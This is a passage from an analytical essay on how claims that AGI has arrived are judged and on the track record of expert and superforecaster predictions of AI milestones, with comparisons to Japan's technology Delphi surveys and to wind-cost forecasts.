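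Academics had been having a similar argument in the journal *Nature*, which published a comment arguing that human-level intelligence is already here and a reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. In a longer version of that reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accept that language models are fluent, score well on benchmarks and have sometimes solved open problems in mathematics. But they object that developers can often game benchmarks, and that AGI has historically meant flexibility in the real world. Gary Marcus replied more bluntly to Huang in September. Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

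Forrester complains in turn that Marcus helped to develop one definition of AGI and then judged Astra by another, a list of ten tasks from a bet he had made. It says some of those tasks sound more like superintelligence. The complaint is fair in general, because anyone with several definitions can wait for the results and then pick the one that gives the answer they prefer, whether that is yes or no.

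The AGI Society tried to avoid this by using many tests at once. A week after Astra's release, it published a table comparing the model's results with decades of proposed tests, including Turing's imitation game, a test of whether a machine can make coffee, and Marcus's ten tasks. Nobody had run several of these tests on Astra. The society also kept evidence about different systems separate. The Navier–Stokes proof shows what OpenAI's internal models can do, but it isn't evidence that Astra could have found it.

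### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

A simple way to sort these disagreements is to ask whether the two sides predict different results. If a believer and a sceptic predict the same result for the next experiment, they are arguing about which label to use.

| Disagreement | Would the two sides predict different results? | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Huang in March and someone who doubts him: can AI build a $1 billion company? | Yes. One expects to find such a company soon, and the other doesn't. | Facts |
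| The *Nature* comment and its critics: do high scores mean general intelligence? | Partly. They may differ on how well models would handle unfamiliar real-world tasks. | Both |
| Forrester and those who require lasting learning: is Astra AGI if it forgets? | No. Both expect it to forget what it learned once the session ends. | Definitions |
| Agüera y Arcas and Bach: do language models count? | No. Neither denies that the models need vast amounts of text. | Definitions |

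The last row comes from Musser's interviews. Agüera y Arcas told him that "we got AGI when we started to have language", a view he has held since his 2023 essay. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, said that a truly intelligent system would reason much better than people despite having read far less. More experiments with Astra would not settle their disagreement, because Bach judges a system by how efficiently it learns and Agüera y Arcas by how many kinds of things it can do.

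Huang's March claim is the easiest to test, which may be why his September claim sounded stronger. Nobody can refute "AGI has arrived" until he says what he means by it. A journalist could get factual claims from the next executive who makes such an announcement by asking for one task that the new system can do and the previous one couldn't, and one that it still can't do.

### Questions settled by credible reports

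Organisers of forecasting questions often can't test a technology themselves, so many write that a question resolves as "yes" if credible sources report that the event has happened. This works well for a rocket launch, which reporters can watch, but with AGI they can usually report only that somebody says it has arrived.

Suppose that in January 2026 a forecasting site had asked, "Will credible media report by the end of the year that AGI has been achieved?" The articles already described would give its judge a choice:

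- If it's enough for a newspaper to report somebody's claim, Kahn's article settled the question as "yes" in March, five months before Astra came out.
- If a publication has to state in its own voice that AGI is here, Forrester's headline could settle it in September, provided that the judge counts an advisory firm as media.
- If a news organisation has to state it in its own voice, none of these articles is enough. Roytburg's headline begins with "AGI is here" but attributes the claim to Huang. The headline in Information Age attributes it to OpenAI and adds that experts disagree.

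Changing a few words in either of the last two headlines would make it a "yes". An editor could settle the question for thousands of forecasters by shortening Roytburg's headline to "AGI is here" to fit a phone screen, even with no new evidence about AI.

A forecaster has to allow for this. Say she gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the deadline, and is 90% sure that the press would report it if it did. The judge accepts a flat statement from any of ten outlets, and each has a 3% chance of printing one by mistake. If the outlets err independently, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%. Her forecast should be

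0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.26 ≈ 29%,

almost six times her probability that AGI will exist. If the rule required three outlets, the chance of a false "yes" would fall to about 0.3% and her forecast to about 5%. In practice it would fall less than that, because outlets copy one another and all of them read Huang's post on the same weekend.

Organisers can improve such a question by ruling out attributed claims and requiring the report to describe a test and its result. Asking about something reporters can see for themselves is even better. "Will a company with no human employees be worth $1 billion?" is a narrower question than whether AGI exists, but a business reporter could answer it from the accounts.

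Missing reports can be evidence too. METR's reasons for thinking Opus 4.6 safe included the fact that the model had been public for months "without any credible reports" of it largely automating a dangerous field of research. How much this proves depends on whether anybody would have noticed. Suppose the model had a 5% chance of being that capable, and that a capable model in public use would have an 80% chance of producing a credible report by then. After months of silence, the probability falls to

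(0.05 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95) ≈ 1%.

If only the developer's staff can use a model, the chance of a report might be 10%. The absence of a report would then lower the probability only from 5% to about 4.5%. A rule of waiting for credible reports will therefore work worst for unreleased systems, which are usually the most capable.

### Consensus reports

Governments can ask experts to write down what they agree on. About a hundred experts contribute to the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They describe what AI systems can do, how good the evidence is for each risk, and where experts disagree about that evidence, but they don't vote on whether AGI has arrived.

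In the flour vat example, the company that owns the pilot plant might announce that "the age of vat flour has arrived". A panel of food scientists might write in a joint text that the plant makes flour at three times the price of wheat flour, that all the members expect electricity costs to fall, and that they disagree about construction costs because nobody has built a full-sized plant. The panel's text is too long for a headline, but a minister can learn from it that the next useful step is to get an estimate from a construction firm.

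A written review also lets experts accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In reviewing Anthropic's case that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, METR broke the case into five claims and rated each for the quality of its reasoning and for whether METR agreed. A yes-or-no vote would have shown that METR agreed the risk was very low, but not that it found the staff poll nearly worthless as evidence.

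Anthropic had a stake in the answer when it judged whether Mythos 5 could substitute for rare expertise in developing new biological weapons, but it still published evidence on both sides. It concluded that the model was near the threshold but had not crossed it, partly because the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and often went along with flawed plans. The company also reported evidence against this conclusion: teams of general biologists using the model had outperformed specialists in the relevant field on a harmless planning exercise. A biologist who gives more weight to that exercise can reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

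Joint texts have their own weaknesses. When a hundred people have to accept every sentence, they tend to choose mild wording, and "some experts disagree" could mean three of them or forty. The group could fix this by privately polling its members on the main questions and printing the numbers beside the text. Joint texts are also slow. Huang declared AGI three days after Astra's release, and no international panel could have answered him that week. But a consensus report can come later and build on faster work. The AGI Society had its table of tests and results ready within seven days, and a larger group of experts could start from such a table, fill in the missing tests, and spend longer interpreting the results.

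## How accurate expert judgement of AI thresholds has been

Nobody can yet score experts' forecasts of AGI. But the same kinds of people have forecast many smaller developments, such as the best AI score on a mathematics test, and some of those forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and specialists, made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics and tried to persuade one another. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that came about:

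| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold level at the Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in July 2025.

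If the figures are the chances forecasters gave to a result at least as good as the real one, a well-calibrated forecaster should average about 50%, not 100%, because half of all results should be better than her median forecast. Both groups averaged well below 50%, and the superforecasters' average was the lower of the two.

It's harder to say how much this counts against the superforecasters, because the four results weren't independent. If they had been, a calibrated forecaster who gave each result a 20% chance, about the most the superforecasters gave any of them, would see all four happen only about once in 600 tries (0.2⁴ ≈ 0.0016). But better language models raised all the scores together, so the results were closer to a single event with a 20% chance, which isn't rare.

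*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an earlier surprise of this kind. In a 2021 contest run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, professional forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022. Many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Their forecasts were much too low, and the tournament's participants, who started in June 2022, also made forecasts that were too low.

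Although the experts did better on AI, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Members of the educated public did far worse than either group, and their typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

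However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend line. Organisers of expert panels could easily publish a trend line beside their results, so that readers can see what the experts added.

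### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Experts were further off about a more important threshold. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of troubleshooting experiments. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent thought this would not happen until after 2030. In a follow-up with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

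Most of the specialists had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But an expert in virology may not know what the newest language models can do, and part of the specialists' mistake was probably in judging the models that already existed rather than in predicting future ones.

The date mattered because the specialists thought an epidemic would be more likely once AI matched the virologists. Their median estimate of the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level. Taken at face value, the result for o3 should therefore have multiplied their estimate by five.

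A second study suggests that this would have been hasty. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory and very little instruction. Their three main tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Active Site randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

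Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30 people) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17 people) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

(The medians for the other 30 people, who were biosecurity experts, lay between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.)

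The virologists erred most in predicting how novices would do without AI. They expected nearly a third to succeed, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The superforecasters came closest in both columns, but the groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The trial was also small. If its two groups were about equal in size, only five people succeeded without AI and four with it. The true effect of AI could then be anything from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6. This range excludes the 15-point rise the forecasters expected, but still allows for a near doubling of the novices' success rate.

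Before seeing the trial's results, these forecasters put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. That was the same as the earlier specialists' starting figure, even though AI had by then matched the virologists. The two groups were mostly or entirely different people, and the forecasters' question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Still, crossing the threshold doesn't seem to have raised forecasters' estimates nearly as much as the specialists had said it would. After seeing the results, the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their median to 0.2%.

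### Do experts underrate scores and overrate effects?

Together, the two biology studies may suggest that experts generally underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate how much it will help in practice. A plausible reason is that a model needs only the right words to pass a written test, while a novice in a laboratory also needs steady hands and enough time to repeat a failed experiment.

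Older forecasts give the rule some support. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from the site Metaculus, and 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that the forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. They also overestimated economic indicators, but by little enough that it could have been chance.

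The forecasts for 2025 fit the rule less well. Epoch AI scored a survey in which 421 people had predicted the best results of the coming year on five tests:

| Test | Best score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
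| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right twice, too high once and too low twice. It was also closer to the result than a "no change" forecast on all five tests, unlike the typical participant's forecasts in the 2022 tournament. Several things may explain the improvement. Forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting three, and the forecasters had already seen ChatGPT. They were also an unusual group. Most had heard about the survey from its organisers' posts and newsletter, and most of those who had worked or studied in AI had done so for five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, so they had less reason to be surprised by rapid progress.

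But even they underestimated one practical effect, AI companies' revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Trebling the correct figure, as the more optimistic respondents might have done, would still have given only $19.2 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

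The survey also covered thresholds that a company judges for itself. OpenAI rated the dangers of its models on a scale from low to critical, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise during 2025. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three rose, so the forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' accuracy, however. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

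Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with biological threats, and Epoch AI concludes from GPT-5.2 that they were wrong. The laboratory trial doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it tested earlier models and counted finished experiments, while OpenAI's rating concerned what a model could enable.

The first half of the rule is fairly well supported, at least for forecasts made before 2025. The second half depends mostly on one small trial, and the revenue forecasts are evidence against it. Forecasts of "practical effects" probably don't all err in the same direction, because the category is too broad. Companies can buy a useful program in an afternoon, but learning to keep cells alive takes a person weeks, and someone could easily underestimate the first effect and overestimate the second.

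### The milestones of 2016

ESPAI's respondents have the longest record. In the first round, in 2016, AI researchers estimated when 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, would become feasible. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the results, pointed out that many of the tasks were forecast to become feasible within ten years, so checking those forecasts would show how reliable individual experts were.

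Levermore (2023) checked the experts' median answers to ESPAI in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. ESPAI calls a task feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, so he allowed a year for that work and compared what AI had publicly done by February 2023 with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, while the experts had expected about 9.

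The experts' average Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Levermore also calculated what they would have scored if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (he gives both 0.26 and 0.27) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29). Both scores are worse, so the experts had the overall pace about right.

The experts were worse at predicting which tasks AI would do first. AI moved faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Someone who gave every task the same 28% chance (9 out of 32) would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the experts. The experts had some skill at ranking the tasks, since randomly shuffling their forecasts among the tasks worsens the score to about 0.27 on average. (Levermore tried one shuffle and got 0.31.) But that skill barely made up for the risk they took by giving different tasks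 very different chances.

The score also depends heavily on Levermore's verdicts, which he calls somewhat subjective. For example, three months after the release of ChatGPT, he decided that AI could not yet write a high-school essay that would get high marks. His method treated the experts' forecast as 10% for 24 of the tasks, and changing the verdict on any one of these tasks would move the average score by 0.025. He was 90% confident that the true number of completed tasks was between 7 and 15. If all the doubtful verdicts concerned these 24 tasks, the score could be anywhere from 0.14, which is good, to 0.34, which is much worse than always answering 50%.

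Other forecasters' scores look similar. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* reports that the combined forecast of the site's users scored 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI, and a version calculated by Metaculus scored 0.182. But these questions differed from the earlier group's and may have been easier or harder, so the scores don't show that either group was better.

A new check would be much more informative now, because the median respondent gave 28 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, and those ten years ended in 2026. Ideally, several judges would decide independently, so that readers could see how much the score depends on the judge.

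### LEAP and the Riemann hypothesis

LEAP began in June 2025, so most of its questions are still open. In one early result, AI reached the programming score years before the panel's median date. Another concerns the longest software task that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert needs for it. The record was 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

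Early checks like these can only make experts look too cautious. A record can't go down, so a forecast that is too low is proved wrong as soon as a model beats it, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong before its deadline. Scoring LEAP's forecasts today on only the questions already settled would therefore show mostly underestimates, even if the panel were perfectly calibrated.

The most famous early result needs the same caution. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Around November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave 38% on a similar question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann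 hypothesis, a Millennium Prize Problem about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof has 17 million lines of computer code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs the next day.

A single success is weak evidence that 60% was too low, because well-calibrated 60% forecasts come true about six times in ten. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the right forecast was 60% or 90%. After one success, the odds are only 90 to 60 in favour of the higher figure, so the reader should still give the lower one a 40% chance. Even someone whose 60% forecasts were perfectly calibrated would get five successes out of five 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08), though ten out of ten only 0.6% of the time. Having hundreds of panellists doesn't help,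 because they all forecast the same event. By contrast, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions, which found that forecasts generally matched how often things happened but were biased in some highly consequential areas.

The proof favours panel experts who gave 81% over those who gave 30% by 2.7 to 1. This is evidence that the first group understands AI better, but not enough to settle the question.

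The early date is more surprising than the success itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the experts' median forecast as a 20.4% chance of a solution by the end of 2030. Spread evenly over the months from mid-2025, that implies only about a 5% chance by November 2026. Even so, a panel that answers dozens of questions should expect a few surprises of that size, and people naturally talk about those rather than the forecasts that went as expected.

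LEAP's question also remains officially open, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, has to recognise the solution. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance among mathematicians. If AI only assisted, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. Headlines such as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) therefore don't settle the question, and neither does the successful verification announced in The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026).

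Because of the two-year wait, the 2027 version of the question will almost certainly resolve as "no", even though AI helped to prove the hypothesis in 2026. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP report, noticed the rule and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2% will score very well because he read the rules carefully. For the Poincaré conjecture, an earlier prize problem, the institute's announcement came seven years after the solution was published, so even the 2030 version could resolve as "no". The experts' 20.4% may therefore have been partly a forecast of how long the institute would take. If they allowed for a two-year wait, their forecast implied a chance of a proof by November 2026 that was nearer 8% than 5%.

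Small differences in wording matter here too. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the system to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The 17 people who had answered by June 2026 gave a median of December 2035. A proof that a mathematician found with Claude doesn't prove them wrong, because the system didn't work independently. ESPAI's respondents in 2016 gave a 50% chance that by 2066 AI could both think up and prove theorems worthy of the top journals. Proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't strictly meet that description, since Bernhard Riemann thought it up, but 2066 now looks decades too late.

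### A finding that came from a spreadsheet error

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that a misread spreadsheet had led Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala to conclude in a 2012 paper that AI experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed with this finding.

The spreadsheet listed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, but no column recorded who was an expert. Eight columns recorded how each person had reached the prediction, for example with a causal model or a philosophical argument. One of these was "expert authority", which seems to have meant that an expert gave an opinion without reasons, or that somebody else relied on expert opinion. The analysis treated the 62 predictions with that label as the experts' and the other 33 as the amateurs'. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others were counted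 as experts for some predictions and as amateurs for others.

Armstrong then compared the predictions by the type of person who made them:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups do look different, though Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". AGI researchers were the most optimistic, perhaps because people who think AGI is far off rarely choose to work on it. The correction removes a bad reason for ignoring the experts, but it doesn't show that they were more accurate, because a difference between two groups doesn't establish which is right.

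A related criticism is that experts always put AGI about two decades away, but the earlier ESPAI surveys don't fit that pattern. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2014 paper, also by Armstrong and Sotala with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, for a persistent tendency to predict AGI in 15 to 25 years. They note that ESPAI's 2023 date for HLMI, 2047, still falls in that range. But Levermore gives the 2016 median as 2056, which was 40 years away, and the 2022 date was 38 years away. The surveyed researchers expected a much longer wait and then shortened it as AI improved.

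### From dated questions to a broad threshold

One aim of the 2022 tournament was to find out whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant future than those who forecast it poorly. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. In the survey for 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. With so few questions, luck strongly affects accuracy scores and could hide a real connection. But for now, a government can't use these scores to decide which group to believe about AGI.

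The record is more useful for judging separate parts of the threshold than the whole. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system to do professional work well, at a limited cost, as a product on sale. AI has often done well on tests earlier than experts predicted, so someone who thinks good test results will quickly lead to good work has reason to suspect that LEAP's median of 2050 is too late. There is much less evidence to help someone who expects a long delay between the two, because hardly any scored forecasts concern that delay.

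Subtracting a fixed number of years from every expert's date would also be a mistake. Forecasters learn from their errors, as the good results for 2025 suggest, and some have already moved their dates a long way. In *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), experts say that superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Adjusting such a forecast for the caution of 2022 might correct for an error that the forecaster has already fixed.

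Better forecasters won't remove the problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best people at traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to less conventional ones. Whether society will have been transformed is a very unconventional question.

The tournament's one dated question about AGI itself is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that it exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%. The outcome will depend as much on Bostrom's standards as on AI. We would probably learn more from repeating the laboratory trial, because it measures what people can do with AI rather than what somebody calls it. After learning that only 5.2% of the AI-assisted novices had succeeded, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted 7% for a repeat with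 2026 models and 11% for one in 2030. If 30% succeeded, we would know that experts can underestimate AI's practical effects as badly as they have underestimated its test scores.

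## How expert judgement has done on earlier technologies

Most forecasts of AI are too recent to show how experts do over twenty or thirty years, but Japan has much older forecasts of other technologies. Its government has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, asking experts when they expect hundreds of technologies to arrive over the next three decades. The first five surveys contained 4,320 topics, ranging from solar cells to drugs that stop cancer spreading, and each survey drew between 1,300 and 2,500 responses (Yokoo 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*).

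### Japan's record

Later panels of experts have gone back to the old topics and rated each one as fully, partly or not realised. The Institute for Future Engineering (2011), in *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* ("A study of the realisation rate of the Delphi survey"), gives their ratings from about twenty years after each survey:

| Survey | Rated in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
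| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

In 2009 the panels assessed the topics from all five surveys and judged that about 70% had been at least partly realised. Yokoo reports that the share of fully realised topics grows with time, but that about three in ten remain unrealised even after decades.

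Whether 70% is a good result depends largely on what "partly realised" means. If stricter judges had rejected half of the partly realised topics from 1992, that survey's success rate would have fallen from 68% to 39%. Some of the ratings look generous. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from 1992 that came true more than five years early, and the panels rated all thirteen as only partly realised. One was AI that mimics the brain's thought processes. Another was that human efforts would bring the Earth's heat budget into balance, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that the climate was still warming in 2009.

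The judges were also experts from the same fields as the forecasters. They sat on the twelve panels, with 135 members in all, that designed the next survey, according to *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010) by NISTEP, the government institute that runs the surveys. They settled each rating by discussion, according to the Japanese version of Yokoo's article, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (2010). Few of them can have answered the 1971 questionnaire, but they were helping to run the project, and a high success rate reflected well on it.

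A later evaluation relied more on documents. The Institute for Future Engineering's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023) ("Survey on the status of realisation of future science and technology") covers 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. The evaluators first looked for press releases and news articles, then questioned experts about the topics these didn't settle, and finally had people experienced in such forecasting review the ratings. They also arrived at about 70%, even though the 2009 panels had rated 147 of the topics as unrealised. This is some reassurance that the earlier panels weren't wildly lenient, although NISTEP commissioned this evaluation too.

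These percentages don't measure whether the experts got the dates right. The 2009 panels didn't compare forecast years with actual ones, because it is often hard to say when a technology arrived. The percentages also depend on which topics the organisers chose, since easy topics would produce high percentages whatever the experts knew.

### Where the Japanese experts went wrong

The success rate was high for the environment, safety, health and life science, and low for transport and energy. A high share of information technology topics were fully realised. The experts also seem to have had some idea of what would come first, because topics they expected early were more likely to come true.

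In life science, the experts were often too cautious. The 1992 survey had 46 life-science topics with forecast dates of 2010 or later, and by the end of 2009 the panels considered 29 of them at least partly realised. In energy and in space, only one or two topics beat their dates in this way. Yokoo attributes part of this caution to the method, because a median hides the forecasts of the few experts who see a breakthrough coming. She gives the example of cloning, where experts in the sixth survey expected practical cloning of livestock from body cells in 2015. Just after they answered, in February 1997, Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. The error is smaller than it looks, since a single sheep isn't a practical technology, but the experts evidently didn't know how far the research had already got.

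For other topics, the forecast date kept getting later. In 1977 the experts expected a practical way to stop cancer spreading by 1993. They changed the date to 1999 in 1982, 2002 in 1987 and 2007 in 1992 (taking the earlier date where two fields gave different ones). The ninth survey gave 2023 for a drug that would do this. Each forecast was 13 to 17 years ahead, so a reader in 1992 could have learned more from the earlier forecasts than from the new one.

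The experts did better on a question about shogi, or Japanese chess. NISTEP's *科学技術予測調査の実施について* (2018), a set of slides on the surveys, shows that in 1997 they expected software to beat the Meijin, the holder of one of the game's most prestigious titles, by 2013. The program Ponanza did so in 2017, four years later than expected, which is a small error for an event twenty years away. Shogi has fixed rules, programs were improving steadily, and everyone could see who won.

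Sometimes the experts foresaw a need but chose the wrong technology to meet it. In 1992 they expected an international network of digital telephone lines by 2004, but a rival technology made it unnecessary. Yokoo reports that rival technologies account for about 30% of the unrealised communications topics in the 1987 and 1992 surveys. The surveys also asked repeatedly about large solar cells made of amorphous silicon that would convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity. That never happened, but ordinary crystalline silicon panels now routinely exceed 20%. A government that wants cheap electricity should therefore ask experts about the price of solar power rather than about a particular material.

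### Wind power and the trend line

Price forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of technologies that end up "partly realised", and energy experts' recent price forecasts have been too pessimistic. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reported forecasts that 163 wind specialists made in 2015. The median forecasts were that costs would fall by 35% to 41% by 2050, depending on whether the turbines were on land, fixed to the seabed or floating. Five years later the researchers surveyed 140 experts about the same three types. Berkeley Lab's *Experts' Predictions for Future Wind Energy Costs Drop Significantly* (2021) reports that the new forecasts of future costs were half the old ones.

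The second group expected wind energy costs to fall by 37% to 49% by 2050, not much more than the first group had forecast (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021, *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*). The main difference was that the second group started from a lower cost. Taking the middle of each range, the two surveys together imply that costs had already fallen by roughly 45% in about five years (1 − 0.5 × 0.62 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 0.46), more than the first group had expected over 35 years.

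Would a simple formula have done better? Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested experts against two. In one, named after Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage every year. In the other, Wright's law, they fall by a fixed percentage every time total production doubles:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − r)ⁿ

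Here r is the fraction by which the cost falls each time production doubles. Suppose vat flour costs three times as much as wheat flour and r is 20%. After three doublings, vat flour will still cost about 1.5 times as much. After five, it will cost 3 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.98 times as much, slightly less than wheat flour. Using the formula therefore requires a forecast of production, which may be no easier to make than a forecast of the price.

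Meng and colleagues used formulas to forecast the costs of six energy technologies, relying only on what someone could have known in various past years. They then compared these forecasts and experts' forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The formulas' middle forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and their ranges were more likely to contain those costs. But nearly all the forecasts from both methods were too high for nearly all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because policies, markets and public attitudes changed the whole energy sector, so that costs fell faster than in the past.

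The formulas probably did better because they project past progress forward automatically, while an expert has to work out where the next saving will come from and can't list inventions that nobody has made yet. The experts may also have been overconfident. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts to 2030 for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the formulas'.

This result has limits. The researchers chose the formulas after costs had fallen, when it was clear that trend lines would do fairly well. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* also warns that the study covered one period and a group of related technologies, so the six results aren't independent. Trend lines also need an existing trend, so they can't forecast the first working example of something, which is what governments asked about in 1940.

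### The uranium bomb

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that about a pound of the rare isotope uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. The British government asked the MAUD Committee, a small group of physicists chaired by George Thomson, to judge whether anyone could build such a bomb during the war and whether its military effect would justify the effort.

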